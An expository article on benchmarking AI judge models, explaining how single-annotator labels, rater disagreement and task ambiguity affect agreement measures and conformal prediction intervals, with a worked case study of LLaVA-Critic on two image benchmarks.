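# Human label quality and task ambiguity in benchmarks for AI judges: one annotator or several

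## Model judges, human labels and prediction intervals

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Researchers and developers use judges when quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, dialogue or image captions, and paying people to read every output would cost too much. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found judges in 46% of those from 2025, compared with less than 1% before 2023. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers. Only 16% checked a judge against human ratings.

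Such a check compares the judge's scores with scores from people, who make mistakes and may disagree even when they don't. If only one person has rated each item, the result depends partly on that person's mistakes and opinions.

### What a judge benchmark contains

A scoring judge takes a prompt containing instructions and the text to assess, and returns a number, usually from 1 to 5. Some models also provide the log-probabilities behind that number. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) extract the log-probability of each of the five ratings, which shows whether the model put nearly all the probability on 4 or split it between 3 and 5.

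A benchmark for such a judge needs items, a rating scale, human ratings and a measure of agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) followed the usual steps to build two benchmarks for *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had a language model write 600 sentences of varying sentiment and 600 of varying toxicity. People recruited online rated each sentence from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentiment sentence and fifteen per toxicity sentence, and the average rating became the ground truth. The researchers set some sentences aside as examples for the judges' prompts, which left 501 sentiment sentences and 521 toxicity sentences for the test.

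Most benchmarks have fewer raters. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a single annotator rated each of 5,717 answers to questions about images. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses three software engineering benchmarks with panels of three, six and nine raters.

| Items | Number | Raters per item | Scale | Ground truth |
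|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences rated for sentiment | 600 | 10 | 1–7 | mean |
| Sentences rated for toxicity | 600 | 15 | 1–7 | mean |
| Answers about images (MLLM-as-a-Judge) | 5,717 | 1 | 1–5 | the one rating |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 1,600 | 3 | 1–5 | mean |
| Summaries of computer code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | median |
| Commit messages (notes on code changes) | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | median |
| Java code rated for readability | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | median |

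Suppose five people rate one summary and give it 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A single-annotator label uses one person's rating as the ground truth, so the label depends on which of the five happened to receive the item. It has a 40% chance of being 2 and a 20% chance each of being 3, 4 or 5. A pooled label combines the ratings. Their mean is 3.2, a score that nobody could have given on a whole-number scale. Their median is 3, and their most common value is 2, although 2 has no majority. The label distribution keeps the share of each rating: 40% for 2, 20% each for 3, 4 and 5, and 0% for 1. Strictly, this distribution describes all possible annotators, and five ratings give only a rough estimate of it.

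If a judge gives the summary a 3, it matches the median and differs from the mean by 0.2. If the label comes from one randomly chosen annotator instead, the judge matches it one time in five and is off by a full point on average. A judge that gave the summary a 2, the lowest rating anyone chose, would match a single label twice as often. The annotator variance, which measures the spread of single ratings around their average, is 1.36 for these five ratings. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a scale that spans only four points.

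### Error, disagreement and ambiguity

Annotator variance includes both errors and legitimate disagreement. An annotation error is a rating that the annotator would withdraw on careful reflection. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition. Four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down a reason for each label. At least a month later they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In one pair, the first sentence said that little effort had gone into converting local people to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. One annotator had labelled the second sentence as following from the first, but rejected that label on seeing it again.

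Genuine disagreement occurs when careful annotators rate the same item differently and each would stand by their rating. For example, one reader rates a sarcastic remark about a politician 2 for toxicity and another rates it 5, though both understood the remark and neither would change the rating after a second look. A task is ambiguous when the item or the question leaves more than one rating defensible. If the instruction is "rate the quality of this caption" and the caption is accurate but clumsy, the annotator has to guess whether accuracy or style counts. Ambiguity leads to genuine disagreement, but people also disagree over clear questions because their standards differ.

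Errors are sometimes hard to distinguish from disagreements. Another premise in the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues put the price of newspaper preprints at "as low as 5 or 6 cents", while the sentence paired with it put the price as high as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, which makes it an error by the definition above. But two of the three other annotators found the label reasonable.

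*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between model answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. This suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of disagreement, at least for preferences, though the share due to error will differ from task to task.

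If the five ratings of the summary are imprecise attempts at one underlying score, their average, 3.2, is a better estimate of it than any single rating. If they come from two groups of readers who want different things from a summary, 3.2 describes neither group. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test for telling these situations apart, so that researchers can decide whether to average the labels or model the variation between people. Most researchers average the labels or take the median without checking which situation applies. He et al. use the term "ground-truth illusion" for an aggregate of possibly conflicting judgments that researchers treat as the one correct answer.

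### Measures of agreement

Correlation is one measure of how well a judge matches the labels. It measures how closely the judge's scores and the labels rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that is uniformly too strict can correlate highly with human grades even when its scores are far from them, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out.

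Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge's score and the label are identical. It does not reflect the size of a difference, so some benchmarks, including the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), also report the share of ratings that differ by at most one point.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works for any number of raters and for incomplete data, and on ordered scales it gives larger disagreements more weight. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Alpha is only 0.095 because both observers use the same class for most items, so chance alone would produce almost as much agreement.

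Benchmarks combine these measures with different ground truths. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests judges on three datasets. It uses rank correlation with the mean expert rating for news summaries and with the mean annotator rating for dialogue, and a classification score against the majority vote of physicians for medical answers. The three scores can't be compared directly, and each needs a human baseline, meaning how well one human rater agrees with the others on the same items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an alpha of 0.86 among their raters for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, so the same judge score would mean something different on the two tasks.

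### From a score to an interval

Agreement measures describe a whole benchmark. Someone who sees a judge give a particular answer a 4 has a narrower question: how far from 4 might a person's rating be? Conformal prediction is a method that uses a judge's past errors on labelled items to put an interval around each new score. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only arithmetic. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure, which looks like this for a judge and a target of 90%:

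1. Take some items with human labels that played no part in fitting the judge's predictions. These are the calibration items; let there be 19.
2. Compute the absolute error on each. On one item the judge predicts 3.6 and the annotator gave 4, an error of 0.4. On another it predicts 4.1 and the annotator gave 2, an error of 2.1.
3. Sort the errors. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.1. Multiply 0.9 by the number of items plus one, round up if necessary, and take the error at that position: 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 1.3.
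4. Add and subtract this error from each new prediction. If the judge predicts 3.4 for a new item, the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.7.

The width of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end, which is 2.6 here. On a 1–5 scale, the width can range from 0 to 4. An interval of width 4 is uninformative because it contains every possible rating.

Sheng and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues fit a small statistical model that turns the five log-probabilities into a prediction, which can be used in place of the judge's raw score. Intervals can also vary in width. If the error in step 2 is first divided by an estimate of how noisy the item is, noisier items receive wider intervals. When ratings are whole numbers, an interval from 2.1 to 4.7 contains only two possible ratings, 3 and 4, so Sheng and colleagues move the ends to whole ratings. Moving them inward to 3 and 4 loses no possible rating,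 while moving them outward to 2 and 5 raises coverage but widens the interval.

Coverage is the share of items whose human label falls inside the interval. Split conformal prediction guarantees that a new item's label falls inside with a probability of at least 90%, or more generally 1 − α for a chosen error rate α. If no two errors are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration items. If nothing distinguishes the new item from the 19 calibration items, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has 18 chances in 20 of being among the 18 smallest. This holds whatever the quality of the judge, so a poor judge gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals.

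The method's one assumption is that nothing distinguishes the new item from the calibration items. This is called exchangeability, and it means that every order of the items, including the new one, is equally probable. Drawing all the items at random from one pool satisfies this. Calibrating on news summaries and then scoring legal advice violates it, as does changing annotators, because the label is part of the item.

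There must also be enough calibration items. Under the condition given in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), 90% coverage requires at least nine; with fewer, the interval has to be infinitely wide. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 19 items, coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 items, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

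A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds on average over items, not for each one. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the intervals always contain the label in the large group and never in the small one, coverage is 90%, as required. For a judge, the small group could be the ambiguous items. If the new item in the example is the summary with ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the interval from 2.1 to 4.7 contains two of the five ratings, so its coverage for this item is 40%. Calibrating separately for each kind of task gives a guarantee for each kind. In general, no method can give a useful guarantee for every item, but *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) and similar work offer ways to measure how far a method falls short.

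The interval is for the kind of label used in calibration. Suppose five people had rated each of the 19 items, their mean ratings had replaced the single ratings, and the 18th smallest error was 0.7. For the same prediction of 3.4, the judge's interval would now run from 2.7 to 4.1. This interval covers the next five-person mean 90% of the time, but does not guarantee coverage of any one person's rating. The wider interval from single ratings is also valid, and covers the next annotator's rating 90% of the time. Annotator noise widens intervals by an amount that depends on how many ratings go into each label, so when two benchmarks report different widths for one judge, part of the difference may come from the labels.

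On the calibration item discussed earlier, the judge predicted 4.1 and the annotator gave 2. The judge may have missed a flaw, or the annotator may have misread the scale. It may also be that 2 and 4 are both defensible and another annotator would have given a 4. Conformal prediction records an error of 2.1 in every case. Agreement measures don't separate these causes either. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares three of them and finds broadly similar patterns, with little insight into why judges and people disagree. Judge error is the gap between the judge's prediction and the average rating that an unlimited number of annotators would give, and a benchmark with one rating per item cannot measure this gap directly. The remedy for a wide interval depends on whether the judge, the task or the label is responsible, because a stronger judge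 will not correct a careless label and more annotators will not make a vague question clear.

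## How annotator noise widens a prediction interval

A single item doesn't show how much of the gap between label and prediction comes from the judge and how much from the annotator. Over many items, the two parts combine by a simple rule, which shows how much adding annotators per item could narrow an interval.

### Judge error plus annotator noise

Call the average rating that an unlimited number of annotators would give an item its consensus. The gap between the label and the judge's prediction is then a sum of two differences:

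label − prediction = (consensus − prediction) + (label − consensus)

The first difference is the judge error and the second is the annotator's noise. Suppose each averages zero over the benchmark, and let J be the variance of the judge error and A the variance of the annotator's noise. The gap is the sum of the two differences, so its variance is J + A plus twice their covariance. The covariance is zero because, by the definition of the consensus, the noise averages zero on every item, whatever the judge error on that item. The gap therefore has variance J + A.

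If the label is the mean of m independent ratings, its noise has variance A/m, and the gap has variance J + A/m. Adding annotators shrinks A/m but leaves J unchanged. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) divides the uncertainty about a new rating similarly, and further splits A into people's inconsistency with themselves and their disagreement with each other.

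Suppose the judge error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a 1–5 scale and the annotator noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, so J = 0.36 and A = 0.81. If both are normally distributed, 90% of gaps lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so the 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 × √(J + A/m) points wide. With one annotator, the width is 3.29 × √1.17 = 3.56 points, which is most of the scale.

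| Annotators per label | Standard deviation of the gap | Width of the 90% interval | Coverage of the consensus | Coverage of one new rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 3.56 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.61 | 97% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.68 | 2.23 | 94% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 1.97 | 90% | 64% |

Split conformal prediction would arrive at about the same widths from a large calibration set without any estimate of J or A.

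In this example, annotator noise makes up 69% of the variance when each label comes from one person. Even a perfect judge would have an interval 2.96 wide on such labels, wider than the imperfect judge's 2.61 with three annotators. The benefit of adding annotators shrinks quickly. Going from one to three narrows the interval by 0.95, going from three to eight narrows it by another 0.38, and adding more beyond eight could narrow it by at most 0.26 more.

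For any judge, averaging m labels can narrow the interval by at most a factor of √m, if the gaps keep the same shape of distribution. Since J is at least J/m, the variance of the gap with m annotators, J + A/m, is at least (J + A)/m. Its standard deviation is therefore at least 1/√m of its value with one annotator, and interval widths are proportional to standard deviations when the shape stays the same. The limit is 1.73 for three annotators and 2.83 for eight, and only a perfect judge would reach it. For the judge in the example, the interval narrows by factors of 1.36 and 1.59.

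With the same judge, Kumar and colleagues found intervals about 4.5 times narrower on one image benchmark than on another. Under the bound, averaging alone could produce this difference only with 21 or more annotators per item.

### Covering the consensus or the next rating

The last two columns of the table show that the interval width a user needs depends on which rating they want to predict. The single-annotator interval extends 1.78 points either side of the prediction, almost three standard deviations of the judge error, so it contains the consensus 99.7% of the time. Annotator noise makes it 1.8 times as wide as necessary for predicting the consensus. Predicting the next annotator's rating requires the full width, because a narrower interval of the same kind would contain that rating less than the requested 90% of the time.

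The opposite mistake is to calibrate on the exact consensus and treat the resulting interval as a range for individual opinions. That interval extends 0.99 points on either side and would contain a new annotator's rating only 64% of the time. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) found a similar shortfall in dermatology, where prediction sets calibrated on a panel's vote too often left out individual experts' diagnoses.

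Most pooled benchmarks fall between these cases. Their intervals are calibrated to cover the mean of a few new ratings, which is rarely the quantity people want.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula J + A/m assumes that annotators err independently. If they all favour long answers, averaging cannot remove that bias from the consensus. A judge without the bias would look worse, because its distance from the biased consensus counts as judge error.

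Annotators may also make the same errors on an item, for example because everyone in one batch read the same misleading instructions. If the noise of any two annotators of an item has a correlation of ρ, the noise in the mean of m annotators has variance A × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With ρ = 0.2, eight annotators give a width of 2.55 in the example, only slightly narrower than three independent annotators would give, and adding more annotators from the same batch would never bring it below 2.38.

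A bounded scale also limits the noise. On a 1–5 scale, an item with consensus c cannot have an annotator variance above (c − 1)(5 − c). This allows a variance of up to 4 for a consensus of 3, but only 0.39 for a consensus of 4.9, less than half the value in the example. The noise must therefore be smaller near the ends of the scale, and any large errors there are toward the middle. Intervals near the ends also extend past the possible ratings. For a prediction of 4.5, the single-annotator interval would run from 2.72 to 6.28, and cutting it off at 5 reduces its width to 2.28. A benchmark with many high scores can therefore have narrow intervals simply because the scale ends at 5.

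Noise also differs between items. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on half the items, which are clear, and 1.24 on the other half, which are ambiguous. The average annotator variance is still about 0.81, and the single-annotator width hardly changes, at 3.58. But the interval now contains 99% of ratings on the clear items and 81% on the ambiguous ones. Varying the interval's width by item can help if each item's noise is estimated well.

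The √m bound on widths fails when averaging changes the shape of the noise. For example, suppose the judge is perfect and annotators give the consensus rating, 3, on 85% of items and err by two points on the rest, upward or downward with equal probability. The 90% interval for single labels must include these errors, so its width is 4. In a mean of three ratings, one error moves the label by only two-thirds of a point, and two errors in the same direction are rare. The width therefore falls to 1.33, a reduction by a factor of 3, which exceeds the bound of √3 ≈ 1.73.

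The median would do even better, since it would equal the consensus on 97% of items. But with normally distributed noise, the median does worse than the mean. For three annotators, its noise variance is about 0.45A instead of 0.33A, which gives a width of 2.80 in the main example instead of 2.61. The choice between them depends on whether the noise comes mainly from occasional slips or from many small differences.

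### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives more general results that don't require normal errors. It considers calibration on noisy labels when the target is the clean label, which for a judge would be the consensus. If the model's error on a noisy label is at least as likely as its error on a clean label to exceed any given threshold, the interval covers the clean label at least as often as intended. If these two probabilities never differ by more than u at any threshold, the upper limit on coverage rises by u from its usual value of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

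Independent noise that is symmetric around zero pushes more labels out of a prediction interval than into it when the clean label, given what the model sees, has a symmetric distribution with a single peak and the interval contains its median. If the noise moves each label up or down by z with equal probability, the labels that leave through the upper end of the interval come from a strip of width z just inside it, and those that enter come from an equal strip just outside. The inner strip holds more labels because it is closer to the peak. Calibration then has to widen the interval to cover 90% of the noisy labels. This holds even if the amount of noise varies from item to item.

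Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of annotator noise on 10,000 small photographs of objects and animals, each classified by about 50 people. They calibrated prediction sets on one person's label per image, then measured how often the sets contained the majority label. The single label differed from the majority on about 5% of images. The resulting prediction sets were larger and contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the intended 90%.

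A second experiment resembles a judge benchmark more closely. A model predicted the average attractiveness rating, from 1 to 10, that about 200 people had given a photograph. Averaging ten randomly chosen raters still left some noise in the label, so intervals calibrated on that average were wider than those calibrated on the full panel's average, and they covered the full panel's average more than 90% of the time.

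Noise can also make intervals too narrow. In simulations, Einbinder and colleagues moved each label a random fraction of the way towards the overall mean, up to half, and coverage of the clean labels fell below 90%. An annotator who avoids 1s and 5s adds this kind of noise, if the target is the score they would give when using the full scale. Noise that mostly raised the labels also caused under-coverage when the model was trained on equally noisy data, but not when it was trained on clean data. For any noise that changes the distribution of labels, there is some way of scoring errors that makes coverage fall.

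Einbinder, Bates and colleagues argued in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), an earlier version of their work, that correcting for noise is unnecessary outside pathological cases. That is reasonable if the interval only has to cover the clean label at least 90% of the time. But an interval from 1 to 5 also does that, and a user needs a narrow interval to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

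In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) aim to remove the excess. They work with categories rather than numerical scores, and define a coverage inflation factor as the probability that a clean label's error falls within the calibrated threshold, minus the same probability for a noisy label. Actual coverage equals the intended coverage plus the expected value of this factor, to within a term that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. The factor can be positive or negative, and this result needs no assumption about how the noise arises.

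Estimating the factor requires assumptions because the clean labels are missing. In the simplest case, a known share ε of the labels is random. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the fact that coverage of the noisy labels is, in this case, a weighted average of coverage of clean labels and coverage of random ones.

 

Suppose 10% of ratings on a five-point scale are random. A prediction set containing two of the five possible ratings covers 40% of the random ones. If it covers 90% of all ratings, its coverage c of the non-random ones satisfies 0.90 = 0.9c + 0.1 × 0.4, so c = 95.6%. The method in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* lowers the threshold until this calculated coverage is 90%, which makes the sets smaller, though the reduction can be slight. In a test with 20% contaminated labels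 in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026), a correction based on the true noise process reduced coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and the average set size from 1.54 labels to 1.47.

For less uniform noise, the correction by Sesia and colleagues needs the probability of each true label given each observed label. Bounds on these probabilities are enough for a valid but more cautious correction, and a small set of items with both clean and noisy labels can be used to estimate them. Sesia and colleagues tested the correction on the same photographs that Einbinder and colleagues used, assuming that every wrong label was equally likely. That assumption is doubtful because people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. The correction still kept coverage valid and made the prediction sets smaller, and the reduction grew with more calibration images.

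Numerical labels require an estimate of A, the noise variance. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) trained a model to predict people's ages from chest X-rays. They added normally distributed noise to the calibration labels, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages. In standard deviations of age, the average interval widened from 0.58 with clean labels to 0.95 with noisy ones, and coverage of the true age rose from 90% to 96%. The J + A formula would predict a width of about 0.88, a fair approximation given that the model's uncertainty varied between images.

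The correction starts from the noisy threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step it uses the known noise distribution to calculate how often the interval would cover the clean labels, and it stops before that falls below 90%. With the correct noise level of 0.2, the width fell to 0.67 and coverage was 90.6%. Underestimating the noise level is safer than overestimating it, because an assumed level of 0.15 made the interval slightly too wide, while 0.25 reduced coverage to 88.5%.

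These corrections assume that noise depends on the item only through its true label. This is doubtful for judge benchmarks because a plainly mediocre summary and a controversial one can both have a consensus rating of 3, even though individual ratings vary much more for one than the other. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) instead replaces corrupted labels with imputed ones that preserve the uncertainty in them. Benchmark builders can also collect several ratings for some items, which lets them estimate A directly and J by subtraction.

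### The effect on correlation

Annotator noise lowers correlations too. It adds to the spread of the labels without adding to their covariance with the judge's scores, so:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The judge's true correlation is its correlation with the consensus. Reliability is the share of label variance that comes from real differences between items. If the consensus has variance V across items, reliability is V/(V + A/m), so with V = 1 and A = 0.81, one annotator gives a reliability of 0.55. If the example judge's errors are unrelated to its predictions, its true correlation is √(1 − J/V) = 0.80, but its observed correlation would be 0.59 with one annotator, 0.71 with three and 0.76 with eight.

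Correlation, unlike interval width, depends on how varied the items are. If V were 0.5 instead of 1, the same judge and annotators would produce an observed correlation of 0.33 on single labels, but the interval would still be 3.56 wide.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a mean of m ratings from R, the reliability of one:

reliability of the mean = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

The square root of this reliability is the highest correlation we can expect from a perfect judge. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human semantic ratings, computes ceilings this way and gets results within 0.005 of a separate estimate made by correlating two halves of the raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that observed correlations can occasionally exceed the ceiling because of sampling noise.

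*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) offers a good test of the attenuation formula because 80 people rated the fluency of the same speakers. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.37, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average of all 80. The measured correlation was 0.62. A scoring model that reached 0.62 would match a typical human rater, but a perfect model could reach about 0.99 against the same average.

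Noisy labels don't explain every low correlation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The ceiling, which is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach given that noise, was 0.37 for one rating per image, 0.78 for ten and 0.87 for twenty. The study collected about seven ratings per image on average, which gave a ceiling of 0.74, and the model's correlation was 0.26. Dividing by the ceiling raises this to 0.36, so most of the shortfall remains after allowing for noisy labels.

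The estimate of the ceiling is poor when reliability is very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges against workers' ratings, reports a reliability of 0.093 for average ratings by occupation, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. But the interval around the underlying correlation between half-samples runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be from about 0.14 to 0.40. The estimate also mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks sampled for each occupation, and only repeated ratings of the same response could separate them.

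When annotators agree closely, their labels contain little noise to correct for. Nine people rated 300 model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. A perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.98 with even a single annotator's labels, so any large disagreement between judge and humans on that benchmark must come mainly from the judge.

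## One judge on two image benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge two sets of texts about images, and its 90% intervals were 4.5 times as wide on one set as on the other. They conclude that the task and the quality of the human labels affect a judge's reliability more than the choice of model or interval method. Their results for individual tasks partly support this. The 4.5-fold difference is weaker evidence, because the two benchmarks differ in several ways besides the number of annotators.

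### The comparison

The judge is LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Xiong, Wang and colleagues trained it to evaluate other models' answers about images (*LLaVA-Critic*, 2024). For each item, it receives the image and the text, writes an analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 5.

One benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, contains 5,717 answers from 14 tasks, such as reading charts, solving mathematics problems and assessing the look of a photograph. Each answer has one person's rating. The other, Polaris, contains 8,726 image captions written by captioning models. Each caption's label is the average of several people's ratings, and Kumar and colleagues rounded these averages to whole numbers from 1 to 5. They split each benchmark into random halves, calibrated on one half, tested on the other, and averaged the results over ten splits.

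Their interval method is R2CCP, a form of conformal prediction that treats the rating scale as a series of small categories:

1. Place 41 points along the scale from 0.5 to 5.5, an eighth of a point apart.
2. Train a small neural network on the calibration items. Its input is the judge's log-probabilities for the five ratings, and its output is a probability for each of the 41 points.
3. For each calibration item, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the human label. The less likely the network thought the label, the larger this number.
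4. Find the threshold that 90% of these numbers do not exceed, with the usual small correction for sample size.
5. For a new item, the interval covers the stretch of the scale where the number stays within the threshold.

The interval is short when the network puts nearly all its probability on one rating and long when it spreads the probability from 2 to 5. The network also corrects the judge's biases. If the judge gives 5 to answers that people usually rate 4, the network learns to centre the interval on 4.

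Kumar and colleagues describe training the network and setting the threshold on the same half of the data, and do not mention a further split. The coverage guarantee strictly requires separate items for the two steps, but measured coverage was on target for both benchmarks, so this probably did little harm.

| LLaVA-Critic-7B | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,717 | 8,726 |
| Tasks | 14 | 1 |
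| Coverage | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Average interval width | 3.05 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with labels (Pearson) | 0.402 | 0.906 |
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| Agreement within one point | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| Average absolute error | 1.03 | 0.24 |

Kumar and colleagues express the two widths as 61% and 14% of the score range. These percentages come from dividing by 5, the number of possible ratings, but the largest possible width is 4. The correct figures are 76% and 17%. The ratio between the two widths stays the same.

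On this benchmark, an interval 3.05 points wide is barely narrower than one made without the judge. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, 11.2% of the answers have a label of 1, so a fixed interval from 2 to 5 would contain 88.8% of the labels. Extending it down to 1 for a random 11% of the answers would raise coverage to 90%, with an average width of 3.11. When Kumar and colleagues extended the ends of the judge's intervals to whole ratings, coverage rose to 98.1%, but 69% of the intervals contained all five ratings.

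The average also hides a failure on the worst answers. Before this extension, the intervals contained the label for only 53% of the answers labeled 1. The judge gave 37% of these answers a 4 or a 5.

### Widths by task

Each label in MLLM-as-a-Judge comes from one annotator, so the number of ratings cannot explain differences between its tasks. Kumar and colleagues calibrated each task separately and repeated the analysis with two more judges: Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a general-purpose reasoning model with 15 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google.

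| Task | Material | LLaVA-Critic width | Phi-4 width | Gemini width | LLaVA-Critic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench | aesthetics of images | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| MM-Vet | mixed questions | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.29 | 0.26 |
| WIT | Wikipedia images and text | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.39 | 0.16 |
| COCO | everyday scenes | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Mind2Web | web pages | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.92 | 0.27 |
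| Conceptual Captions | web images | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| TextVQA | text in images | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Bench | general questions | 2.92 | 3.07 | 2.91 | 0.24 |
| VisIT-Bench | varied instructions | 2.96 | 2.90 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| ChartQA | charts | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| ScienceQA | science questions | 3.27 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 0.26 |
| MathVista | mathematics | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 | 0.38 |
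| DiffusionDB | AI-generated images | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.38 | 0.09 |
| InfographicsVQA | infographics | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 | 0.41 |

LLaVA-Critic's widths range from 2.08 for aesthetics to 3.50 for infographics. The order of the tasks is similar for the other judges, with a rank correlation with LLaVA-Critic of 0.93 for Phi-4 and 0.82 for Gemini. Over the whole benchmark, the three judges' widths differ by less than 0.3 points, from 2.85 for Gemini to 3.13 for Phi-4. These comparisons are the best evidence that the task matters more than the model.

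The pattern is stable enough to use in setting thresholds. Kumar and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups by the widths of their intervals in a pilot run, and set a separate threshold for each group. With the interval ends extended to whole ratings, the average width fell from 3.55 to 2.96 on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks it rose from 3.63 to 3.78, and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%.

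It is less clear why some tasks have wider intervals. All three judges share the same labels, so if the people who rated the infographics answers were careless, or disagreed about what makes a good answer, every judge would have wide intervals there. The spread of the labels matters too. If nearly every answer in a task deserves a 4, even a judge that has learned nothing about the task will get a narrow interval. We would therefore expect a similar order across judges from hard tasks, noisy labels or varied answers, and the widths alone don't distinguish between them.

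Some differences must come from the judges, though. On TextVQA, Phi-4's intervals are 3.10 points wide and Gemini's are 2.33, even though the labels are identical. Annotator noise on that task cannot account for much more than 2.33 points, so about half a point of LLaVA-Critic's 2.81 comes from its own errors or a poorer use of its log-probabilities. InfographicsVQA has the widest intervals for LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 but only the third widest for Gemini.

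### Why a judge can rank well and score badly

LLaVA-Critic has its highest correlation on ChartQA, 0.507, but its intervals there are 3.08 points wide. On WIT the correlation is only 0.164 and the intervals are narrower, at 2.38. Kumar and colleagues call this ranking–scoring decoupling, and measure it by subtracting the unused share of the scale from the correlation:

ranking–scoring gap = |correlation| − (1 − width/4)

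The gap is about +0.28 for ChartQA, which they read as good ranking with unreliable scores, and −0.24 for WIT.

Their explanation is that a constant offset makes the scores wrong but doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on order. This is true of raw scores, but it can't explain the wide intervals, because R2CCP learns such an offset from the calibration items and removes it. Intervals that are still wide after this correction mean that people gave quite different ratings to answers the judge rated similarly, and that variation harms the ranking too.

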